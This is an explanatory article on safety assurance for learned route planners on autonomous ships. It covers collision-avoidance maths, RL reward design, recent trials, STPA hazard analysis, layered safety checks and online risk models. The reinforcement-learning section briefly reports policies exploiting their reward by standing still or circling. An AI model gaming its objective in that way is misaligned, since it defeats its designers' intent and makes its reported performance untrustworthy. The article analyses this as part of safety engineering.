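# Safety assurance for learned route planners on autonomous ships

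## What does a learned planner do on an autonomous ship?

An autonomous ship is a vessel on which software does some or all of the work of the officer on watch, such as keeping a lookout, holding a course and staying clear of other traffic. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, calls these vessels maritime autonomous surface ships, or MASS. The term covers any ship that can operate to some degree without human interaction, so it may include a crewed freighter with automatic collision avoidance. The IMO adopted a non-mandatory code for MASS in May 2026, according to *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a bulletin from DNV, a classification society (a company that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them).

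Engineers can write much of this software as explicit rules, but a learned planner gets its behaviour from data or from practice in a simulator. It chooses the ship's path, or its steering and speed.

### The layers of ship control

Ship control works in layers, each planning over a shorter time than the one above it. At the top, voyage planning sets the route as a list of waypoints, hours or days in advance. *A Survey of Recent Machine Learning Solutions for Ship Collision Avoidance* (Sarhadi, Naeem and Athanasopoulos, 2022) reproduces a route of twenty waypoints from Oslo to Trondheim. Below that, path planning and collision avoidance work on a scale of minutes, filling in the track between waypoints and bending it around rocks, buoys and other ships. At the bottom, heading and speed control acts within fractions of a second and turns an order such as "north-east at 10 knots" into a rudder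 angle and thrust.

*Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues, 2019) describes how the layers fit together in a fully conventional system. The top layer is an energy-saving planner that finds a trajectory among fixed obstacles. The middle layer reruns periodically over a shorter horizon and modifies that trajectory to account for moving vessels. The bottom layer has the shortest horizon and deals with vessels that ignore the collision rules.

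A learned component can work at any of these levels. It can choose waypoints, though Sarhadi and colleagues list route planning only among the indirect uses of machine learning, separate from the collision avoidance work that fills most of their survey. It can choose evasive manoeuvres by setting a new heading, speed or rate of turn, which an ordinary autopilot then carries out. Or it can issue thrust and rudder commands directly, so that a single neural network both avoids collisions and steers the ship.

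Whether a planner outputs headings or rudder angles matters for safety. Another component can compare a proposed heading with the chart and the traffic before the ship turns. To check a rudder angle that lasts a fraction of a second, that component first has to predict where the ship will go.

### Encounters with other ships

Most collision avoidance, learned or not, starts from the closest point of approach: the point at which two ships will be nearest each other if neither changes course or speed. DCPA is the distance between them at that point and TCPA is the time until they reach it. Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, treat the first as a measure of how severe the situation is and the second as a measure of how urgent. Let $R$ be the present distance between the ships, $V_R$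 their relative speed, and $\alpha$ the angle between the other ship's relative motion and the line joining the two. Their formulas then reduce to

$$\text{DCPA} = R \sin\alpha, \qquad \text{TCPA} = \frac{R}{V_R}\cos\alpha$$

Suppose the own ship (the one under control) heads north at 10 knots. A target ship (another vessel it must take into account) is 2 nautical miles to the east and 2.5 to the north, heading west at 10 knots. The two are 3.2 miles apart. Relative to the own ship, the target moves south-west at 14.1 knots, and $\alpha$ is 6.3 degrees. DCPA is 0.35 miles, about 650 metres, and TCPA is 13.5 minutes. If the own ship immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard (right), DCPA grows to 1.17 miles and the own ship passes behind the target. The calculation takes little enough computation to repeat for every vessel in range. But it assumes that both ships travel in straight lines,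 and both numbers change as soon as either ship turns.

The law also calls for that turn. The COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, distinguish three encounters between power-driven ships. When two ships meet head-on, each turns to starboard so that they pass port side to port side. When they cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way and, if possible, avoid crossing ahead. When one overtakes another, the overtaking ship keeps clear. In the example, the target is on the own ship's starboard side, so the own ship is the give-way vessel and must take "early and substantial action" under Rule 16. The target is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course and speed.

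The rules are written for human readers. Rule 8 calls for alterations large enough to be readily apparent to the other vessel and warns against a succession of small ones, but it gives no number for either. Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022), in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships*, add that the rules generally apply to only two ships at a time and rely on "good seamanship" in other situations. In a three-ship encounter, one vessel may have to give way to the ship on one side while holding its course for the ship on the other.

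### What conventional planners do well

Engineers had several good ways to plan a ship's path long before anyone trained a neural network to do it. Graph search algorithms, the best known being A*, divide the chart into connected points and find the route through them that minimizes a measure such as distance. Sampling methods such as rapidly-exploring random trees grow branches in random directions from the ship's position until one reaches the goal. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of the ship to work out the best sequence of commands over a short horizon, carries out the first, and repeats the calculation from the new position. The velocity obstacle method rules out every velocity that would lead to a collision and picks from the rest.

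These methods have known weaknesses. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (Meyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2019) separates deliberate planners, which work from a map of the whole area, from reactive ones, which work from the latest sensor readings. Deliberate planners are more likely to reach the goal, but they need a good map and a lot of computation, and moving obstacles make the map outdated. Reactive planners keep up with change but get stuck in dead ends.

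Still, conventional planners have a strong record. Krasowski, Schärdinger and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation*, combined hand-written rules for placing waypoints with an MPC that follows them. They simulated 4,049 critical scenarios. When every vessel used the model, none collided and about 97% reached their goals. The conditions were favorable, with open sea, only power-driven vessels, and every ship interpreting the rules the same way. Even so, anyone proposing a learned planner has to justify it against results like these, which come from a planner whose rules an engineer can read.

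Larsen and colleagues give two reasons for using a learned planner: the COLREGs are too ambiguous for a machine to interpret, and the variety of situations makes classical methods complicated to build and computationally demanding to run. Meyer and colleagues add that a learning method doesn't need equations for the vessel's motion, which have parameters that engineers can often find only by experiment.

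The stronger arguments for a learned planner are practical. A trained network produces its answer in a single quick calculation, and training can expose it to thousands of variations in wind, load and traffic that nobody would want to write rules for. The arguments about ambiguity and equations are weaker than they look. A designer who trains a planner must still define good behaviour, so the ambiguity of the rules moves into the training objective. And if the planner practises in a simulator, somebody must first have modelled the ship for it.

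### How reinforcement learning trains one

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a policy, a function from observations to actions, by trial and error to maximize the reward it collects. The design by Meyer and colleagues is old for this field, but it is complete and small enough to examine in detail, and later designs share most of its structure.

The simulated vessel is 4 metres wide, has a top speed of 2 metres per second and must follow a given path through a field of stationary circular obstacles. Its 225 range sensors cover a 240-degree arc out to 150 metres. Feeding all 225 readings to the network would make learning too hard, so the designers grouped them into 25 sectors. For each sector, an algorithm computes how far the vessel could travel before the gaps between obstacles become too narrow for its hull. The network receives those 25 numbers along with the vessel's forward, sideways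 and turning speeds, its distance from the path, two measures of how far it is off course, and a setting called λ. It outputs a propeller thrust and a rudder angle every 0.14 seconds.

The reward has a part for following the path, a part for keeping away from obstacles, and a constant charge for every step:

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{path}} + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{obstacle}} + r_{\text{exists}}$$

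$$r_{\text{path}} = \left(\frac{U}{U_{\max}}\cos\tilde{\chi} + 1\right)\left(e^{-0.05|e|} + 1\right) - 1$$

Here $U$ is the vessel's speed, $\tilde{\chi}$ its course error and $e$ its distance from the path in metres. A vessel on the path at full speed in the right direction earns a reward of 3 per step. The same vessel 20 metres off the path earns about 1.7. The obstacle term is a penalty that varies with the inverse square of distance, so a sensor reading of 10 metres counts a hundred times as much as one of 100 metres. An obstacle directly abeam counts about a seventh as much as one dead ahead at the same distance.

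Without the constant penalty, a vessel that sat still on the path, far from any obstacle, would earn 1 per step. The designers set the penalty at 1.2λ, so that standing still loses 0.2λ per step and full speed gains 1.8λ. The follow-up from the same group, *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), names standing still and going in circles as typical ways in which RL policies exploit a reward, maximising it without behaving as the designer intended.

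Training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train several of the planners described below. PPO runs the current policy in the simulator and estimates whether each action led to a better or worse result than usual for that situation. It then makes the better actions more likely and the worse ones less likely. A clipping rule removes any incentive to change an action's probability by more than 20% in one update, which keeps a batch of lucky results from ruining the policy. Meyer and colleagues trained for 1,157 episodes, or more than four million time steps, which took about 48 hours on a laptop processor.

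During training, the network received a newly drawn λ as an input for each episode, so users can adjust how cautiously a single trained policy steers by changing λ. In tests on 100 random obstacle fields per setting, the policy reached the goal in 84% of episodes at λ = 0.9 and strayed 22 metres from the path on average. At λ = 0.001, it succeeded in 99% of episodes and strayed 41 metres. At λ = 0.00001, it succeeded every time but strayed 67 metres, often by going around a whole cluster of obstacles. At λ = 1, the formula multiplies even the collision penalty of 2,000 by zero, but the policy still reached the goal in 87% of episodes, presumably because a collision ends the episode and prevents any further reward.

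All of that took place in a calm sea where nothing else moved. The 2020 follow-up added target ships. It extended the sensors to a full circle, since other vessels can overtake from behind, and gave the network the velocity of the nearest moving obstacle in each sector. A policy with no memory needs this velocity to distinguish a moored ship from an approaching one. The follow-up also weighted the penalties according to which side the target ship was on, to make the policy more likely to follow the COLREGs. Larsen and colleagues later replaced those penalties with a collision risk index built from DCPA, TCPA and related quantities. In both studies, the target ships used in training sailed in straight lines and never reacted.

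### Learned planners in 2025 and 2026

The same basic approach is still in use. *ASVSim (AirSim for Surface Vehicles)* (2025), a simulation framework, includes an RL policy for a model of the small experimental ferry milliAmpere. The policy takes in distances to waypoints, heading, motion, the previous action and 36 sectors of lidar (laser range) readings, and it outputs the force and angle of the rear thruster. As a small safety measure outside the network, the designers restricted the angle to a band covering 4% of its range, because wider settings gave ineffective or unstable actions.

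*Navigation-GPT* (2025) describes a planner that uses two language models. The smaller one suggests what the target ships should do, and the larger one then decides what the own ship should do. In a three-ship encounter, the planner proposed turning to starboard onto a course of 18 degrees, slowing to 6 knots and staying in communication with the other ships. A general-purpose DeepSeek model without external tools also avoided the other ships in the same encounter, but manoeuvred more than necessary.

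The bigger change is that learned planners now run outside simulators. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to control the two thrusters of a 36 kg catamaran tasked with collecting floating waste. Training took about ten minutes on one graphics card. They used domain randomization, adding random errors to the simulated drag, thrust, balance and disturbances.

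They first compared the policy with an MPC in a second simulator, over 399 combinations of goal and starting speed for each condition. The policy succeeded nearly every time, however far they shifted the boat's centre of mass, while the MPC's success rate fell sharply. On the water, they hung a 4 kg weight on one side of the boat and towed a net of half-filled bottles, and the policy still performed reliably. The MPC used a simplified model of the undisturbed boat, so the comparison shows how a wrong model affects an MPC, but not how well an adaptive MPC would have done. None of these tests included obstacles, so they provide evidence about steering but not about avoiding ships.

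The main result for collision avoidance on a sizeable vessel is *Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which used PPO to train a policy that picks one of 18 headings once a second. A conventional controller then sets the throttle and rudder. Before each choice, a velocity obstacle check removes headings that would soon lead to a collision. In simulation, the policy succeeded in 93% of runs along a coastline with fish farms and 90% of runs into a port, compared with 70% and 67% for a pure velocity obstacle controller. Two other RL policies had the same safety ideas written into their rewards but no check on their actions. One succeeded in 77% of coastline runs and 47% of port runs, and the other in 83% and 77%. Much of *Sim2Sea*'s advantage may therefore come from the hand-written check.

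Cui and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, on a 17-ton vessel in busy open water at 10 knots. The vessel reached its goals smoothly and without collisions, and they believe this is the first successful trial of its kind at that scale. The coastlines and fixed obstacles were virtual, though, copied from the simulator's map onto open water. Data on real ships came from AIS, the transponder system vessels use to broadcast their position, course and speed. A qualified operator stayed in the cabin, ready to take over.

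The paper presents these trials as tracks on a chart, without giving a success rate or scoring the policy for obeying the COLREGs. A version of the policy trained without domain randomization swung back and forth along its path. Another version, which had no record of recent observations, lost control of the vessel and ran into obstacles. The velocity obstacle check did not prevent this because it assumes the ship can change heading instantly.

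Gonzalez, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution*, went further in separating what a vessel learns from what engineers prescribe. Up to eight small craft searched a 100-by-60-metre stretch of river for simulated swimmers. The networks were trained with an evolutionary algorithm instead of RL. It keeps a population of 50 networks for each craft, scores teams by the number of swimmers they rescue, and mutates the best. The networks handle only the search. One hand-written behaviour applies the COLREGs, another keeps the craft inside the area, and a final filter overrides the thrusters if two craft threaten to come within 13 metres of each other. The craft avoided collisions on the water, but that result reflects the whole system, since the networks in this design may learn without any of the traffic rules in force.

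### Why a high success rate is not a safety claim

Meyer and colleagues and Cui and colleagues trained policies that succeeded in 84 to 100% of simulated runs. Even a 100% success rate doesn't show that a planner is safe, partly because a limited number of runs can't rule out a small failure rate. If a planner succeeds in all of 100 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. A ship that made one such passage a day could then fail about eleven times a year. The numbers for *Sim2Sea* come from three training runs with ten tests each, so a 90% success rate means 27 successes out of 30, and the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

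More runs would narrow those margins, but they would not fix the larger weakness that every success rate is an average over situations somebody chose. Meyer and colleagues generated their test situations with a program that scatters twenty round obstacles near a path, and different obstacles would have given a different percentage. Murray and colleagues point out that engineers can measure a learned model's performance within the domain of its training data but cannot feasibly guarantee it in every possible situation. The encounters that sink ships may be rare in the test set or missing from it, and would then have little or no effect on the average. An arrival rate also does not count near misses, or manoeuvres that broke the rules on any reading but happened to work.

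A safety claim must therefore state the conditions it covers. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which one system or function is designed to work. The operational envelope (OE) is the set of capabilities and limits within which the whole ship may operate; Lloyd's Register, another classification society, includes in it the division of tasks between people and automation. A fallback state is a predefined state that the ship enters when it cannot stay within its OE. The IMO's code for MASS covers all three in its chapter on operational context. The 100% that Meyer and colleagues measured, for example, supports a claim about a small, slow boat in flat water with stationary obstacles.

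## What can go wrong, and which component should catch it?

Designers of autonomous ships increasingly use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, to look for failures that never appeared in testing. Unlike older hazard analyses, which start from parts that break, STPA starts from commands that are unsafe in the situation where a controller gives them, whether or not anything has broken. This suits a learned planner, which can run a ship aground while every sensor and rudder works as specified.

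### The steps of STPA

The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A loss is anything the ship's stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a damaged hull or an oil spill. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* (2023), an analysis of navigation software for autonomous ships, lists only two hazards: another vessel inside the ship's safety domain (the zone it must keep clear around itself) and a fixed obstacle inside it. A radar fault is a cause rather than a hazard, so the analyst considers it later. Each hazard can be restated as a safety constraint, such as that the ship must keep other vessels out of its safety domain.

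The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. In *A framework to model the STPA hierarchical control structure*, Chaal, Valdez Banda and colleagues (2020) put a shore control centre at the top, above a "virtual captain" that monitors the ship's other functions. Every controller needs a process model, a representation of what it controls, and feedback has to keep that model up to date. Chaal and colleagues trace most accidents that arise from interactions between components to errors in a process model. A learned planner's process model includes the tracks of other ships, the chart and its own ship's motion. It also includes whatever the network learned in training, which nobody can read.

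In the third step the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. Farokhi, Basnet and Valdez Banda (2025), in *Mitigating Unsafe Control Actions in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, use the four standard prompts:

- the controller does not give the command when the ship needs it;
- it gives the command in the wrong situation, or gives a wrong command;
- it gives the command too early, too late or out of order;
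- it stops too soon or carries on too long.

The last step is to find loss scenarios, the ways each unsafe control action could come about. Farokhi and colleagues sort the causes by whether they arise in the controller, the feedback that reaches it, the path from the controller to the actuators, or the process under control. Each cause then leads to a further design constraint. STPA uses worst-case assumptions throughout, so it shows that something can happen without estimating how often.

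### Unsafe control actions of a learned planner

An analyst can often trace an unsafe command from hand-written software to a rule in the code, but a neural network has no such rule. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces part of the analysis with experiments. It divides a mission into phases, tests the trained policy on each separately, and adds disturbances such as sensor noise, delay and wind until something goes wrong. Its example is a delivery drone, but the approach carries over to a ship, whose phases might be leaving the berth, following a channel and crossing open water.

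Applied to a ship's planner, the four prompts give at least these unsafe control actions:

1. The planner holds its course when the ship should give way, because the encounter is unlike anything in its training. A tug towing a barge on a long line can look like two separate ships with open water between them.
2. It takes a short cut over a shoal, because the reward counted progress and distance from other ships but left out the depth of water. Here the policy performs exactly as trained.
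3. It turns towards a ship that has already moved, because the track is wrong or late. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, simulated tracks that were 2 seconds old. At the average speed of their 2-metre boat, a vessel covers more than its own length in that time.
4. It orders a route the hull cannot follow, because the simulator or the planner's model made the ship too agile. Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, who built a conventional planner, assume that the ship can stop and turn on the spot. That is reasonable for the research vessel they modelled, at low speed, and wrong for most cargo ships.
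5. It steers over a wreck or a shifted sandbank, because the chart is out of date. All the equipment works, and the planner's data agree with one another.
6. Its new plan arrives too late, and the ship follows the old one into traffic that has changed. Gezer and colleagues allow 16.7 seconds for a new plan, the time their ship needs to sail 50 metres. A conventional optimiser in the tests by Zhang and colleagues took 298 milliseconds per decision in a system that needs a command every 100. Their learned policy took about 1 millisecond, so with a learned planner the delay is more likely to come from the sensors or from the checks around it.
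7. It returns to its original track before the other ship is past and clear, because the reward for following the path outweighs the penalty for closeness as soon as the distance starts to grow.

Farokhi and colleagues also analyse another controller in the structure, the remote operator who approves the navigation plan. The operator is a safeguard, but they find that the operator can also introduce unsafe control actions by approving a wrong or unclear plan, approving a good one too late, or failing to approve it at all.

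A constraint such as "the ship must not enter water shallower than 6 metres" applies to the whole ship. STPA doesn't require the planner to enforce it, and when the planner is a network that nobody can inspect, it is usually better for another component to do so.

### Combining STPA with failure modes and Bayesian networks

*Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* compares STPA with an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), on the same piece of software. In FMEA, the analyst works upwards from the parts, listing how each can fail, why, and with what effect. The analyst then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a priority number, here between 1 and 75.

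The obstacle detection module is one of 18 sub-modules in the navigation system. FMEA found seven failure modes in it, including missed obstacles, false alarms, wrong classification and delay. STPA examined one control action, providing obstacle information, and found 10 ways it could be unsafe and 20 loss scenarios that could cause them. Both methods found that obstacle information could arrive too late. Only FMEA found the unstable algorithm and inadequate sensor coverage. It also recorded the existing safeguards, which STPA leaves out because it is a worst-case analysis. STPA found two faults that FMEA missed: incomplete information, and an obstacle that appears in one reading and vanishes in the next. The second matters a great deal to a learned planner, which may start a turn and abandon it each time the obstacle flickers.

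The case study then merges both sets of results into a Bayesian belief network (BBN), a graph in which causes point to the events they make more likely. Causes such as limited training data lead to loss scenarios, then to unsafe control actions, hazards and losses. The network has no probabilities yet, so it shows how the dangers are connected but not how likely they are. The priority numbers are also weak evidence, because four experts supplied the scores as a demonstration and multiplying the scores hides important differences. For example, a rare fault of the highest severity (5 × 1 × 3) gets the same 15 points as a frequent fault of the lowest severity (1 × 3 × 5). The list of hazards is the useful result, but it covers machine learning thinly, and the paper names mislabelled and biased training data as risks that the analysis missed.

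A BBN with probabilities can also run during the voyage. Chaal and colleagues describe how Utne and others (2020) turned the results of an STPA into a BBN for controlling risk on an autonomous ship. The online risk models used with ship planners today follow the same pattern.

### Dividing the checks

*Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* points out that no standard prescribes how to divide navigation software into components. The table gives one workable division for a ship with a learned planner. The time horizons are typical orders of magnitude.

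| Component | Question | Data it needs | Time horizon | If the check fails | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is around the ship, and how sure is that? | Radar, cameras, lidar, AIS, satellite position | The present, updated about every second | Exclude the suspect sensor, report higher uncertainty | Objects no sensor picks up; what other ships intend |
| Learned planner | Which course and speed make progress and keep clear? | Tracks, own motion, intended route | A new decision every second or faster | No check of its own; propose again from new data | Anything missing from its inputs, training or reward |
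| Independent route check | Is the water deep enough, is the manoeuvre legal, and can this hull follow it? | Current chart, tide, draught, turning and stopping data, tracks, COLREGs | The whole proposed route, minutes | Reject the route and give the reason | Chart errors; dangers that break no single limit |
| Online risk model | How likely is harm along the route, and how severe? | Tracks, depth, weather, traffic, state of equipment | The whole proposed route, minutes | Reject the route or request a less risky one | Factors left out of the model; whether the ship can steer the route |
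| Safety layer | Does the next command leave a safe way out? | Own motion, nearby tracks and obstacles, a model of the ship | Seconds to tens of seconds | Correct or refuse the command | Traps beyond its horizon; ships missing from the tracks |
| Supervisor | Are the other components fit to stay in control? | Their status, delays and disagreements; the operational envelope | Continuous, for the whole voyage | Switch to the fallback controller or a fallback state; alert the operator | Errors on which all components agree |
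| Remote operator | Does this situation need human judgment? | Video, chart, alerts and plans over a radio link | Tens of seconds to minutes | Take over or order a fallback state | Whatever the link or display leaves out; dangers that develop in seconds |

Murray and colleagues explain that the perception system must report its own accuracy so that the navigation system can determine whether the data are good enough for collision avoidance or whether to call the control centre. They also warn against relying on an operator to stay alert through hours of automatic sailing, so the ship has to raise the alarm. They think a rule-based system is probably best for this, which is a good reason not to make the supervisor another neural network.

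*Risk mitigation by design of autonomous maritime automation systems* (Dittmann and Blanke, 2022) uses a similar division in its design for a 12-metre harbour bus for 25 passengers. One supervisor handles navigation, a second handles the platform (propulsion and other machinery), and a third coordinates them and communicates with the human in charge. Engineers can test each module without the rest of the ship because the modules exchange only messages defined in advance. The paper gives no results from tests on the water.

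### Why one score is not enough

Keeping these checks separate is less simple than combining them in one number for the planner to minimise, but it prevents a good value for one from offsetting a bad value for another. In a weighted sum, a large enough saving in distance could outweigh the danger of shallow water.

A route can avoid every obstacle and still be too risky, so a plain obstacle test is not enough. *Risk-Aware Obstacle Avoidance Algorithm for Real-Time Applications* (Kaya, Gezer and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional planner that trades path length against the probability of collision or grounding. A geometric test rejected any path through an obstacle, whatever the weighting. When length had most of the weight, the accepted paths still had an average hazard probability of 15%, and the worst reached 51%. Shifting most of the weight to risk reduced the probability to zero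 but made the paths 30% longer. These percentages come from a simplified risk model and 50 simulated runs per setting, so they can be used to rank routes but not to predict accidents.

A low-risk route may still be one that the ship cannot follow. Gezer and colleagues generate paths made of straight segments with corners of up to 45 degrees, and a ship with an ordinary propeller and rudder would swing wide at each corner. Smoothing the path makes it easier to follow but can invalidate the risk check. Kaya and colleagues score the path for risk before fitting a smooth curve to it, and they describe no second check on the curve. The path should be smoothed first, so that the risk model scores the track the ship will actually follow.

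COLREGs compliance also needs its own check. Gezer and colleagues left the rules out of their risk model and acknowledge that their planner may pass a vessel on the forbidden side if the risk there is low. Their model also considers only the target ship with the smallest DCPA, so it can underestimate the risk when three ships are each moderately close.

Each separate check takes time, and together the checks may reject every proposed route. The supervisor needs a rule for that case before the ship leaves port, because a ship at sea keeps moving even when it has no approved plan.

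### One encounter in a narrow channel

A ship with a draught of 4 metres heads north along a narrow channel at 5 metres per second, about 10 knots. A ferry 600 metres east and 700 metres north of the ship is crossing westwards at the same speed. If neither changes course, they will pass 71 metres apart in 130 seconds. The planner's proposed route turns 25 degrees to port, leaves the channel over a shoal and passes ahead of the ferry.

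The plan increases DCPA from 71 to 130 metres, so a test that required only 100 metres between ships would accept it. The perception component detects no fault either, since radar and AIS agree on where the ferry is.

The independent route check rejects the plan. The charted depth over the shoal is 4.5 metres, which is below the ship's 6-metre minimum and would leave half a metre under the keel. The ferry is also on the starboard side, so under the crossing rule the ship should keep out of its way and avoid passing ahead.

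Neither objection would apply if an old chart showed 6.5 metres and the rule for narrow channels obliged the ferry not to impede a ship that can navigate safely only inside the channel. The route would then break no single limit. The online risk model should still reject the route because it combines shallow water, a close crossing and a lack of room to escape, each of which makes the others worse.

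Without either check, the safety layer would have to correct the plan, and it would act too late. The ship would reach the shoal after 50 seconds. A safety layer that looks 20 seconds ahead would detect nothing wrong for the first 30, then steer the ship back to its northerly course to avoid the shoal. By then the ferry would be closer, and the two ships would pass only 36 metres apart. The correction would prevent the grounding but create a worse encounter than the one the plan was meant to resolve. A longer horizon would help, but only if the layer's predictions stayed accurate that far ahead.

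The supervisor should end the disagreement before it uses up those 50 seconds. If the planner produces no acceptable route within a few seconds, the supervisor hands over to the fallback controller, which keeps the ship in the channel and slows it down. At 3 metres per second, the ship would pass behind the ferry at a distance of 292 metres. All these distances assume that changes of course and speed take effect at once; a real ship needs more room. The remote operator receives an alert and can confirm the decision, but the ship should not have to wait for an answer.

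### When every layer fails together

All of those checks took the ferry's position from the same list of tracks. Suppose the ferry's AIS transmitter is off and its radar echo merges with the shoreline, so the ferry never enters the list. The planner then treats the channel as empty and holds its course. The route check finds deep water and no traffic, the risk model reports low risk, and the safety layer finds nothing to correct. The supervisor therefore finds all four components healthy and in agreement.

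Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault defeats several safeguards that were supposed to back each other up. Let $q$ be the probability that the shared track list omits a ship on a collision course, and let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the probabilities that the planner, the risk model and the safety layer each fail to deal with it when the track is correct. If those three failures are independent, the probability that nothing prevents the collision is

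$$P = q + (1-q)\,p_1 p_2 p_3$$

If each component fails 1% of the time, an invented figure, the product of their failure rates is one in a million. But if perception misses one such ship in a thousand ($q = 0.001$), $P$ is about one in a thousand, and even perfect components downstream would hardly lower it. A safety argument that multiplies the components' failure rates and leaves out $q$ would therefore underestimate $P$ by a factor of about a thousand.

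The design by Zhang and colleagues has this weakness. Their learned policy and their safety layer both read target positions from a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines noisy measurements into a track. For 3 seconds in each test run, they fed the filter positions that were 2 seconds old, with errors about ten times the filter's assumed level. In runs with three to six target ships, their own policy, whose training gave less weight to unreliable tracks, collided 8% of the time. Four other learned policies collided 14 to 24% of the time, though the difference between Zhang's policy and the best of these was not statistically significant. Some of the collisions may not have been caused by the bad data.

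The safety layer widens the zone around a target ship when the ship's position is less certain, but it can't do this for a ship that has no track.

A safety filter with independent logic can still fail along with the neural network it checks if both rely on the same data. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, applied STPA to a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft into formation, with a safety filter on the network's output. They treat common-cause scenarios as a separate category. The filter is designed to be completely independent of the network's control structure, but both need the lead aircraft's position. If they get it from one source, an error there affects both. The test plan adds a second monitor and a human safety pilot, who can check the lead aircraft's position by looking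 out of the window.

The safety layer could bypass the track list by receiving raw radar or lidar distances. It could then block any course towards a strong echo, whether or not perception has classified it as a vessel. Waves and rain would cause some false alarms.

Dittmann and Blanke instead make the shared list harder to corrupt. Their system compares radar, cameras, AIS and the chart, and excludes a sensor that disagrees with the rest. Near the coast, it checks the satellite position against charted buoys and the outline of the land on radar, which can expose a false satellite signal. Cross-checking lowers $q$, but it can't reveal a small wooden boat in fog that every sensor misses, and every downstream component still depends on the shared list.

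Tracks are the most obvious thing that layers share, but the planner, the route check and the risk model may also all use the same outdated chart. If the designers took the safety layer's model of the ship from the training simulator, an error in that model makes the planner order a turn the ship cannot make and the safety layer approve it. Layers can also share an assumption. Gezer et al. and Zhang et al. both predict that target ships will hold their course and speed, and all their simulated target ships do so. A real ship that turns unexpectedly would make every prediction wrong at the same time. An STPA can uncover such dependencies if the analyst traces each component's feedback to its source and marks the sources that components share.

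### Which combinations exist

No published ship architecture appears to combine a learned planner, an online risk model and a safety layer as three separate components. The closest work may be a 2024 paper by Wang, Zhang and others on risk-informed collision avoidance. Zhang and colleagues cite it among reinforcement learning methods that account for both risk and the COLREGs.

Pairing a learned planner with a safety layer is the most common arrangement. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) combines a policy for a simulated model supply ship with a predictive safety filter, which makes the smallest change to a command that keeps the ship safe. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) uses the same combination. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) combines a learned planner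 with guarantees about compliance with traffic rules. The systems by Zhang and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues also pair a learned planner with a safety layer. Of these five systems, only the one by Cui and colleagues has steered a full-size vessel.

Gezer and colleagues and Kaya and colleagues each connect an online risk model to a planner, but neither planner learns, and neither system has a separate layer that corrects commands. Heiberg, Larsen and colleagues combine risk and learning in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs*, where the policy trains on a collision risk index. That may produce a more careful planner, but the ship still has no independent check on what the planner proposes.

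Computing time is probably not the reason the three are separate. Gezer and colleagues need 0.19 milliseconds for one risk calculation, and they need tens of thousands of calculations because their planner searches many possible routes. Checking a single proposed 1-kilometre route at 25-metre intervals would take 40 calculations, or about 8 milliseconds.

Many learned planners are harder to check because they output only the next heading or thruster command, not a route. Before a risk model can score the next two minutes, another program has to simulate what the policy would do and how the other ships would move. At ten decisions a second, the simulation has to run the network 1,200 times, which would take about a second at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured. The accuracy of the resulting route depends on how well the simulation predicts the other ships' movements.

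## How does an online risk model judge a planned route?

While the ship is under way, an online risk model estimates how likely harmful events are and how severe they would be. It takes the current depth, traffic and weather as inputs and produces a separate estimate for each point the ship might pass. Risk analysts have traditionally estimated risk at the design stage, as an average over a year or a fleet. Such an average doesn't show how the risk differs between a clear morning in open water and a foggy evening in a narrow sound.

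Overlapping teams at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim developed the series of risk models that led to the route planner by Gezer and colleagues. None of the planners they combined with these models is learned, so their results show what a risk model can compute and how fast, but not how well it would restrain a neural network.

### From a hazard analysis to a belief network

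System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) identifies hazards but does not quantify them. In *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships*, Utne, Rokseth and colleagues (2020) proposed turning STPA results into a Bayesian belief network (BBN) that the ship could run during the voyage.

Each node in a Bayesian belief network (BBN) represents an uncertain factor with a few possible states, such as visibility, which may be good or poor. Arrows run from causes to effects. Every node with incoming arrows has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each state of that node for every combination of its causes' states. When a sensor establishes the state of one node, the network uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the others.

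Suppose visibility is poor 20% of the time, and the ship detects obstacles late in 30% of encounters in poor visibility and 5% in good visibility (all invented numbers). With no information about the weather, the chance of late detection is 10%. If a sensor reports fog, that chance rises to 30%. The network can also infer visibility from detection. If the ship has just detected an obstacle late, the chance that visibility is poor rises from 20% to 60%.

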